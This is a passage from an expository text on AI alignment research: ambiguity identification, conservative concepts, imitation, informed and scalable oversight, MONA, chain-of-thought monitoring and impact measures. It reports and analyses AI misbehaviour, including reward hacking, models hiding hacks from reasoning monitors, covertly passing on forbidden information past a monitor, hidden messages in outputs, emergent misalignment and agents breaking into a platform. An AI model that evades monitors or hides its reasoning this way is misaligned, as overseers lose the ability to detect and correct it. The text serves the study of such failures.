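Both agendas include the problem of noticing what the training examples leave open. In the 2014 agenda, ambiguity identification means taking a set of examples and a model of the world, and finding the dimensions along which the examples provide no information. In the 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues call the problem inductive ambiguity identification, and seek robust ways for a system to detect such gaps and question the user only when necessary. In a talk that MIRI published, Taylor gave the example of a classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs. People know that a wild cat is a cat, but the examples don't show this, so a good classifier would report that the case is ambiguous.

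The usual illustration is a story about tanks. In the 2016 agenda's version, the US Army trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, with remarkable success. The researchers grew suspicious and found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

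This probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no original source. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the kind of tank, the weather and how anyone noticed the mistake. MIRI's papers also differ. Soares tells of tanks hidden in woods on a cloudy day, but the 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus that he and Taylor's group both cite has the tanks in the woods on a sunny day. That article calls the story a "legend" in a passage reproduced in *Detecting Tanks*.

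The most likely origin of the story is a question from the audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk around 1963 about a network that could detect tanks in photographs, and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his suggestion. A study from the early 1960s trained a small classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs, but the surviving accounts report no such failure, and its method of preparing the pictures seems to have removed differences in overall brightness.

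A similar mistake did happen in the research group of Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, which trained a classifier to recognize 54 classes of insect. Students photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the parts of each picture it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and not the insects. The essay recommends using real cases like this one instead of the tank story. It also argues that modern image classifiers are less likely to rely on brightness, because engineers routinely vary the brightness of training pictures.

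The tank story is useful for stating the problem exactly, even if it is fiction. A learner that only asks about borderline cases might not discover its mistake. Arbital's *Inductive ambiguity* describes a system that has settled on brightness and shows the user meaningless patterns of medium brightness to find the boundary. The user, who doesn't understand what is going on, says that none of them is a tank, so the system concludes that tanks are very bright. It needed to detect that the photographs fitted two quite different concepts and ask which one the user meant.

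### A learner that knows what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) precisely defines a kind of learning, usually called KWIK, in which the system must either answer correctly or say "I don't know". The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, one of which is true, and receives cases one at a time. It fails if it gives an answer that is off by more than a small tolerance. If it says "I don't know", somebody tells it the answer. It can say this only a limited number of times, and its probability of failure must stay below a small limit.

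When H is finite and the answers contain no errors, the method is simple. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits what it has been told so far. It answers when all of them agree and asks when they don't. Suppose that it has seen Soviet tanks in sunshine, labelled "yes", and American tanks under cloud, labelled "no". Four hypotheses fit these examples, and they disagree about two new photographs:

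| Hypothesis: "yes" means | American tank in sunshine | Soviet tank under cloud |
|---|---|---|
| a Soviet tank | no | yes |
| a bright picture | yes | no |
| a Soviet tank in a bright picture | no | no |
| a Soviet tank or a bright picture | yes | yes |

The first case is the American tank in sunshine. The hypotheses disagree about it, so the learner asks the user, who says "no". That eliminates the second and fourth hypotheses. The remaining two disagree about the Soviet tank under cloud, so the learner asks again. The user says "yes", which leaves only "a Soviet tank", and the learner can answer every case from then on without help.

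The learner needed two questions here and could never have needed more than three. Whenever it asks, at least two hypotheses disagree, so the answer eliminates at least one hypothesis but never the true one. A learner with |H| hypotheses therefore asks at most |H| − 1 questions. Li and colleagues apply this to a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever present unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, so the learner can predict fights after at most 89 questions. A learner that memorized the result for each possible group separately might need 1,024.

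The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the cases. Most methods assume that new cases resemble the training examples. That assumption fails if, for instance, the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks. It also fails when a system's own choices determine what it sees. Li and colleagues describe a traveller who learns the costs of roads by using them. A learner that fills in missing costs with plausible guesses can settle on a route that costs 13 and never discover one that costs 12. A KWIK learner identifies the cost of the untried road as unknown, tries the road, and finds the route that costs 12.

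A learner that must never make a mistake can need far more questions than one that may guess makes mistakes. Some rules require several yes-or-no features to be present at once, such as "has tracks and a turret and a long gun". If there are n possible features, a learner that may guess can find the rule after at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2). For 40 features, that means at most 41 mistakes or something like a million questions. Unreliable answers further increase the number of questions. If a person labels a certain kind of picture "tank" only some of the time, the learner needs about 1,060 labels, by Li and colleagues' formula, to learn how often to within 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence.

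### When no hypothesis is right

This assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set. Suppose that the operators want to identify enemy tanks, and that the American army has captured a few Soviet ones. The right rule is then "a Soviet tank in enemy hands", which was not among the four hypotheses. The user answered both questions correctly, but the only hypothesis left is "a Soviet tank". When a captured tank appears, there is no other hypothesis to disagree with this one, so the learner labels the tank "yes" without querying the user.

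The learner may also never find out that it was wrong, because in a KWIK problem it hears the right answer only when it says "I don't know", and it has stopped saying so. If it had asked and the answer had contradicted its last hypothesis, it would have known that its set of hypotheses was faulty. Li and colleagues say that if the true hypothesis is missing, the limit on the number of questions still holds, but the answers are no longer guaranteed to be accurate. This is the normal situation for human values, since nobody can be sure that a set of hypotheses includes the right one. Carey's objection to the off-switch game is another form of the same problem.

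Taylor and colleagues looked for ways to relax the assumption. István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári had designed a version of KWIK that tolerates some missing hypotheses, but the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for simple linear rules. Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time. But its assumption about new cases is nearly as strong as the usual one, and one error in 20 is too many if a single error could be disastrous.

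Taylor tried a Bayesian approach, in which a learner has a prior distribution Q over possible rules while the real rule comes from an unknown distribution P. She assumed only that Q contains a "grain of truth":

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k for every rule f

If k is 100, the learner must give a probability of at least 0.005 to a rule whose true probability is 0.5. Its probabilities can be badly wrong as long as it doesn't almost rule out the right rule. In the talk she reported early results suggesting that a learner could do fairly well under this assumption and avoid catastrophic behaviour in some settings. The assumption is weaker than the one behind KWIK, but someone still has to choose a Q that gives the right rule a reasonable probability.

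### Screwdrivers and burritos

A system can also deal with an open question by assuming the safer answer. Only the 2016 agenda lists the problem of conservative concepts, which is how to train a classifier to form useful concepts that exclude highly unusual examples and edge cases. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has seen detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and now has to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept a tiny screwdriver that is cheaper to make but useless. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and the system can't reproduce any of them exactly, so nothing it made would count as a screwdriver.

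According to the Alignment Forum's *Conservative concept*, a conservative concept should be fairly simple while accepting as few things as possible. Suppose that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of some concept. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule, but it also accepts −1 and 9^999. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts the least, but it is just a list. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is the middle ground, slightly more complicated than "all odd numbers" but accepting much less.

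The article also describes a machine that has seen five burritos and five other things, and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the five other things contained poison, the simplest rule for telling the two groups apart need not exclude poison. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example, but the machine might then make one with ricin, and if they added that too, one with radioactive iodine. All five good burritos were free of every poison, including those the designers never thought of, and a sufficiently narrow concept would preserve that shared property. A more familiar remedy is to penalize the classifier heavily for accepting anything it should reject, but this doesn't help when the training set contains no poisoned burritos, because the classifier never gets the chance to accept one and be penalized.

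Edge cases matter most when a system searches for them. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a classifier misclassify it. In a well-known case, a classifier identified a photograph as a panda with 57 per cent confidence, then as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence after Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy made a tiny change to the picture. A machine that tries to make whatever its classifier most confidently classifies as a screwdriver is searching for adversarial examples. Taylor and colleagues note that adding correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training set leaves others to be found, and that people may find the strangest ones hard to label.

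They also consider training a second system to distinguish the machine's products from real screwdrivers, but that system might reject everything the machine makes over a detail such as the wrong shade of paint. Barnett's proposal to consult a language model about which outcomes are good has the same weakness. A model can judge ordinary outcomes well and still be wrong about the few that a powerful optimizer selects for their high ratings.

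*Conservative concept* extends the idea to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people normally do, rather than build microscopic machines to assemble it. If only an unusual plan would work, the planner could mark the unusual step for a person to check. But familiar methods are not always good. The article gives the example of a conservative machine with the goal of producing smiles, which might give people heroin, an existing drug and an established way to make people feel pleasure.

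A comment on Arbital questions whether conservative concepts need separate work. Suppose a burrito is whatever a reliable identifier would call a burrito, given enough time. A system that can learn what counts as "definitely a burrito" then has an incentive to make only those, without special instructions, because they earn its reward. This objection is reasonable when such an identifier exists, but designers want conservative concepts mainly for cases where nobody can reliably check the result, such as a burrito containing a poison that no test can detect.

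### The robot and the cat

Ambiguity identification and conservative concepts are closely related. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of things that are unambiguously positive. In the tank example, Soviet tanks in sunshine are the only cases that all four original hypotheses classify as positive. A conservative classifier would accept those and reject the Soviet tank under cloud, whereas the KWIK learner queried its label.

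The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a household robot that finds no food in the refrigerator and cooks the family's cat. The robot's examples of ingredients might have included chicken, beef and lentils, but no pets. A robot that identifies ambiguities would ask the family whether the cat is food, while one with a conservative concept of food would assume that it isn't and order a takeaway.

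If the robot asks a person, it gets the right answer and learns from it, but someone has to be available and the robot has to recognize that the case is unclear. Assuming the safe answer works when nobody is home, but the robot will refuse some good meals. It also requires the designers to know which answer is safe. A narrow concept of food is safe because the robot acts only on what it accepts as food, whereas a smoke alarm with a narrow concept of fire would dangerously fail to sound when a fire looked unusual.

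### Guessing and misgeneralizing in trained models

Paul Christiano suggested in a comment on Arbital that ambiguity is mostly a problem of whether a system is motivated to ask, rather than of its learning ability. In his view, a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say if it showed them two possible ways to classify a strange case.

Research on language models gives this some support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model never loses by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 per cent, an error costs 3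 points. A guess that is right with probability p then earns

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

on average, which is more than nothing only if p is above 0.75.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models recognize when not to answer. The questions came from 20 datasets and included some with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at this. Training models to reason at length made them worse at it by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training usually helps. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the systems of late 2026, but the study shows that more capable models are not necessarily readier to admit that a question is open.

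When training examples leave the goal unclear, a wrong guess can produce a capable system with the wrong aim. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal that also fitted its training. This differs from reward hacking because the reward during training may have been entirely correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

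*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying case in language models. The researchers trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The examples fit both the narrow lesson "write insecure code" and the broader lesson "be malicious". On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. The original model never did this. When the researchers kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

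Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking followed the same pattern when the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable. In both cases a little context ruled out the harmful interpretation, as the user's answers ruled out "a bright picture" in the tank example. But the researchers supplied that context themselves, after seeing what the model learned without it. Ambiguity identification would require the models to flag that their training examples had two meanings, and they did not.

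## Imitating people and helping them judge the system's work

A system that is unsure what people want can ask them. Taylor and colleagues considered an extreme version of this idea, in which the system's only goal is to do what a trusted person would have done, given time to think. Robust human imitation is the problem of designing and training machine-learning systems that pursue this goal well, even on complex, difficult tasks.

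If the system's goal is to imitate a trusted person, designers don't have to write down everything people value, or trust that a learned version of it is right in cases nobody has examined. Taylor and colleagues cite Christiano's argument that a perfect imitator would get results no worse than the trusted person would get with the system's abilities. But designers give up plans that no person would have thought of. The imitator can work faster than the person and in many copies, but it repeats the person's mistakes.

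Even this goal needs careful wording, because a system designed to work out exactly what somebody would have done could learn a great deal by operating on that person's brain. Taylor and colleagues therefore ask whether anyone can define a measurable score that always rises as the imitation improves.

### Training against a detector

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", the 2016 agenda, suggests starting with a system, A, that learns to answer written questions as one particular person would, using a large collection of that person's earlier answers. A second system, B, sees an answer and guesses whether it came from the person or from A. Training rewards B for guessing correctly and A for fooling B. If B could detect every difference, A could succeed only by answering exactly as the person does.

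A real detector misses some differences between A's answers and the person's, and training does not push A to remove those. The quality of the imitation is therefore limited by how well the detector can judge the task. Suppose the person answers correctly 95 per cent of the time and A does so 60 per cent of the time, and both always write grammatically. A detector that can judge only grammar would do no better than chance, so A would stop improving. A detector that could also check the answers would attribute right ones to the person and wrong ones to A. It would be correct 67.5 per cent of the time, so training would push A to improve.

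Taylor and colleagues also considered variational autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct the hidden steps behind each example. These models can efficiently imitate only "reversible" procedures, whose steps can be recovered from the result. A person who secretly picks two large primes and writes down their product is hard to imitate this way, because nobody knows a fast method for an ordinary computer to recover the primes.

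Copying an expert may also be harder than doing the expert's job. A system needs to understand engines to design a jet engine, but to produce the design a particular engineer would have chosen, it may also need a detailed model of that engineer's psychology, including habits that don't affect whether the engine works. In that case, developers who only want a good engine would find it easier, but less safe, to build a system that designs one directly.

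Of later systems, large language models come closest to this idea. They are first trained to imitate people by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. A model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text, and on average no model can score higher than one whose probabilities match the writers' own. This is close to the measurable score that Taylor and colleagues wanted, and it needs no detector. But the model learns to imitate everyone who wrote the text, rather than one trusted person who has had time to think.

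It also lacks the robustness Taylor and colleagues wanted, which was a guarantee that a system would eventually make no significant mistakes. It barely penalizes rare disasters. A model that matches the writers exactly, except for doing something terrible once in 1,000 answers, loses only −ln(0.999), or about 0.001, per answer.

### The plagiarized novel

A system can do what a person would approve of instead of copying what the person would do. Christiano called such systems approval-directed agents. An early example is TAMER, a 2009 method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone. In TAMER, a person rates a learner's actions, and the learner chooses each action for the approval it expects, without planning further ahead. An approval-directed agent can use ideas the person would never have had, as long as the person can recognize that they are good.

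An overseer can be smarter than a system and still misjudge its work. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that people train to write original novels. The system could copy an existing novel and disguise it with a simple rewriting scheme. A reader with both books side by side would see the copying at once, but the reader doesn't know which book to compare, and a text search would miss it. Plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect, so a system much less intelligent than the reader may still get away with it.

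Informed oversight is the problem of training a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that wants a weaker agent A to maximize some utility U, but rewards A according to B's own estimate of U. This works if the estimate is "efficient" relative to A, meaning that A can't predict where B will be wrong. But if A writes novels and knows it has copied one from an existing book, it can predict that B will misjudge that novel, however clever B is.

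Suppose an original novel by the system scores 6 points, and a copied masterpiece scores 9 if nobody notices the copying and 0 if somebody does. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, copying scores 7.2 points on average, so the system copies. It would write its own novel only if the chance of detection were above a third.

Taylor and colleagues give an even harder case, in which a system that draws pictures could hide an encrypted message in their random-looking detail. Without the key, an overseer can't effectively distinguish such a picture from one without a message, and being more intelligent doesn't help the overseer do so.

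One response is to increase the penalty as detection becomes less likely. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes this and traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. If an overseer catches one copied novel in 1,000, a penalty of 9,000 points means that copying loses points on average. But a system that learns by trial and error responds only to penalties it has received, and after 500 copied novels there is still a 61 per cent chance that it has never been caught. The penalty can also make honest writing unprofitable. If the overseer wrongly accuses one original novel in 1,000, penalties take an average of 9 points from honest writing, more than the 6 it earns.

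### An action and a report

Christiano suggested training the system to produce both an action and a report that helps the overseer evaluate it. If the action is writing a novel, the report might list the books that the novel refers to or copies from. The overseer would use the report to score the action, and the system would get a separate score for how informative the report is. The report should be as informative as possible even when it ruins the action's score, for example by revealing that the novel is plagiarized.

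The simplest rule adds the two scores. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the rule causes trouble when a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the action. In the novel example, suppose that a full report earns 1 point, an empty one earns nothing, and a full report of plagiarism reduces the novel's score to 0. The system's options are then:

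| Novel | Report | Expected score for novel | Score for report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Copied | Full | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied | Empty | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |

The system copies a novel and reports nothing. If a full report earns 3 points instead, writing an original novel scores 9 and copying scores 7.2. But this assumes the overseer can recognize an incomplete report. A report that names a few harmless influences and leaves out the copied book might also earn 3 points, which would bring the total for copying to 10.2. The overseer may therefore need to know what a report should reveal before they can measure how informative it is.

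Nobody knows what form the report should take, either. A list of sources can reveal plagiarism but not a hidden message, and a report designed to reveal both may miss a third offence that its designers didn't consider. Taylor and colleagues wanted a format open-ended enough to cover all three, and a way to train a system on the combined goal.

### When feedback is expensive

Taylor and colleagues distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, a problem that Dario Amodei, Christiano and others described in 2016. Scalable oversight concerns how to supervise a system well when human feedback takes a lot of time or money. For example, a week of careful reading might always expose a plagiarized novel, but nobody can spend a week on every novel. Informed oversight concerns cases where even a week of reading wouldn't expose the plagiarism, because the system that wrote the novel is complex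 and possibly deceptive.

Later writers often use the term "scalable oversight" more broadly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes it as improving people's ability to distinguish good behaviour from bad, a description that also covers much of informed oversight.

The usual way to reduce the cost of feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano, Amodei and other safety researchers developed. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. Training then rewards the main model for answers the second model rates highly, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a lot of training. This does not improve the judgements themselves, and Farquhar and colleagues note that models trained this way can become sycophantic, telling users what they probably want to hear.

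In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed improving people's judgements through debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. In their first test, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4 per cent of digits from random pixels and 88.9 per cent when two debaters, one honest and one not, took turns choosing the pixels.

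In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, which helps an honest debater considerably. A debate would expose the novel's plagiarism only if the opposing system recognized the copied book and could show it to the judge.

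Another approach trains a system to give answers that a weaker checker can verify. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2024 on school mathematics problems. They trained a small model to judge solutions, a larger "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the small model would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong ones that it would also accept. Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool. People with little time also became better at judging the helpful model's solutions, though worse at judging the sneaky one's. The method needs problems with known answers so that solutions can be labelled correct or wrong during training, and many of the tasks that worried Taylor and colleagues have no known answers.

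### Approval without looking at results

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned approval-directed agents into a training method. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to everything that follows from it, roughly

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

where r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are later ones, and γ is a factor of at most 1. MONA uses only

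r₁ + A

where A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. In one test, a simulated agent has to push a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. Pushing in one box as intended earns 0.9 if it takes 10 moves. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes, which earns 1.7 if it takes 30 moves. With ordinary training, the agent learns to do this. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns neither a reward nor approval, so the agent pushes in one box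 as intended.

In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

The third test used invented loan applications. The model had to summarize each application without giving the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers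 changed only the nationality on each application, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its summaries were conveying nationality. When the model was trained with MONA instead, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

The monitor may not have taught the first model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality covertly. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

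MONA works only if approval is independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary, the summaries conveyed nationality again. The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers. A system that delivers a plagiarized novel whole has cheated in a single step, so MONA does not solve informed oversight. MONA's designers advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

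MONA also limits performance. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, for which they prefer better monitoring. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

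### Written reasoning as a report

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This lets a reader see how a model reached its answer, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares it to showing one's working. Like Christiano's report, a chain of thought accompanies an action and can help an overseer judge that action. It is also in ordinary language, so it can mention offences that no designer listed in advance.

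Developers do not usually reward a model's chain of thought for being informative. Training shapes the reasoning to produce answers that score well, and whatever it reveals to an overseer is a by-product. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore called monitoring this reasoning a promising but fragile opportunity. It recommended that developers use such monitoring alongside other safety methods and consider how their decisions might damage it.

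Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes such damage in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, the use of words related to hacking fell by 61 per cent, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

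If those features track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Open hacks fell from about 89 to 80, while silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who only read the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the silence. This was a look back at one small run, not a planned experiment, but it fits the arithmetic of the novel, where the system loses points for confessing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

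Even if training leaves an agent's reasoning alone, the agent still has a motive to evade a monitor that watches its actions. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) analyses agents that are rewarded for completing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Whenever breaking the rule brings a higher net reward on average, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle, not as evidence of what people want. More training can then make an agent less safe, because it gets better at avoiding the monitor. The paper offers this as an explanation for the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An analysis of incentives can show that such behaviour would be rewarded, but not that training produced it in that case.

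Christiano wanted to reward informativeness directly, and Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do something similar. Their method samples several pairs of reasoning z and output o for the same prompt x. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, it rewards the reasoning in pair i by

log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [ average over k of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ]

The reward is large when a model's output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other samples. With two samples, if an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the reasoning makes no difference, the reward is zero. No monitor is used in training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. A further penalty discourages the model from changing what follows from a given piece of reasoning,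 and so from inventing a private code.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. At first the model cheated in 86.3 per cent of its solutions, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating. Afterwards the model cheated in 26.6 per cent of its solutions, and the monitor caught 37.4 per cent of the cheating. False alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Without the penalty on private codes, the monitor caught 54.5 per cent of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1 per cent of honest solutions.

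This is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. The reward also measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, which is not quite what an overseer needs. A detailed outline might predict a plagiarized novel very well without showing where the plot came from.

Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide anything there. Cheng points out that one model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did have strong control, which nobody had measured when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

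*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) then looked for causes. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture can let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it does write. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources that also links better text prediction to more unwritten reasoning.

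OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI's formal arguments that its systems are safe depend partly on being able to monitor them. Monitors can also examine a model's actions or internal computations, but so far OpenAI has also relied on the written reasoning.

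## Limiting side effects and limiting effort

An overseer will sometimes miss a system's mistakes, so MIRI's researchers looked for two ways to keep those mistakes small. An impact measure is a formula for how much a system changes the world, which designers can use to penalize unnecessary changes. Mild optimization limits how hard a system tries, so that it stops once it has achieved its goal well enough. Limiting one of these doesn't necessarily limit the other, because a machine can knock down a wall in its way with little effort, or spend a year computing where best to hang a picture.

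Of these two problems, the 2014 agenda includes only limiting side effects, under the name of domesticity. The problem is how to safely motivate an intelligent agent to have a low impact. Soares and Fallenstein mention three difficulties. Nobody can simply tell an agent not to affect the physical world, because its own memory is physical. It is hard to restrict the agent to its own hardware without also letting it turn a circuit board into a radio, as Layzell's circuits did. And whatever the agent does influences its programmers, who influence the world in chaotic ways.

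The 2016 agenda lists impact measures and mild optimization as separate problems. Taylor and colleagues wanted to penalize unnecessary side effects without penalizing intended ones. They also wanted the system to warn its operators of any large effects its task might have. Designers can list penalties for any particular task, but they can't foresee every kind of damage.

### A world without the system

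Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked out a general penalty, and Taylor and colleagues drew on an early draft of it. Their agent maximizes

U = u − μR

where u is its score for the task, R measures its impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. They give u an upper limit that the agent can get close to without much difficulty. Otherwise the agent might accept a huge impact in exchange for a huge score.

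To measure R, the agent compares its predictions for two worlds, one in which somebody turned it on and one in which nobody did. The worlds will always differ in the positions of some atoms, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by millions or billions of varied facts. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one complete set of values for these facts, a possible penalty is

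R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

The agent only estimates the probabilities of the facts, so nobody has to measure the facts themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an agent could not gain great power without noticeably changing some of those probabilities. Using probabilities also means that unpredictable accidents don't count as large impacts. For example, an AI might happen to swing a close election by giving an undecided voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, but this doesn't count if the AI could not have predicted which way the voter would go.

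Choosing μ is harder. The operators could start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. But the agent might do nothing through a million small reductions and then do something dangerous after the next one. There may be no safe value, because the news that an AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy and the future development of AI.

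Armstrong and Levinstein therefore looked for ways to permit particular large effects. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs each calculate one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser at it. Each AI considers only the worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser will miss anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has a low impact. Both AIs are in fact switched on, so the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it. This fails if either AI can see that the other is on.

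The agent also calculates the penalty itself, using its own prediction methods. Armstrong and Levinstein were not fully reassured by the argument that an agent committed to low impact would keep those methods sound when it modified itself.

### The empty house

In Taylor and colleagues' version, the system predicts what a few important features of the world would be if it followed its plan, and what they would be if it followed a "null policy" of doing nothing. The penalty is the distance between the two predictions.

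Suppose somebody asks the system to build a house for a homeless family. The system should not tear down nearby houses for materials, but it should let the new house improve the family's life. An impact measure that compares the outcome with doing nothing counts both the demolition and the improvement as impact, so the system might get a lower impact score by keeping the family out of the house. Taylor and colleagues make this point about a system building a house for its operator.

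For example, let the finished house earn 5 points, the building work count as 1 unit of impact, and the family's new life count as 10. With μ at 0.3, the results are:

Family moves in: U = 5 − 0.3 × (1 + 10) = 1.7

System locks the family out: U = 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 4.7

The system locks the door. Raising μ makes this worse, and lowering it reduces the protection for the neighbours' houses. The flaw matters even more for a task like curing cancer, where the intended consequences are enormous.

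Taylor and colleagues suggest sorting effects by causal order. In a causal graph like those used in decision theory, the family's new life is downstream of the finished house because it results from the system achieving its goal. The destruction of the neighbours' houses happens on the way to the goal. If the penalty ignores everything downstream of the goal, the system gets 4.7 points when the family moves in and gains nothing by locking the door.

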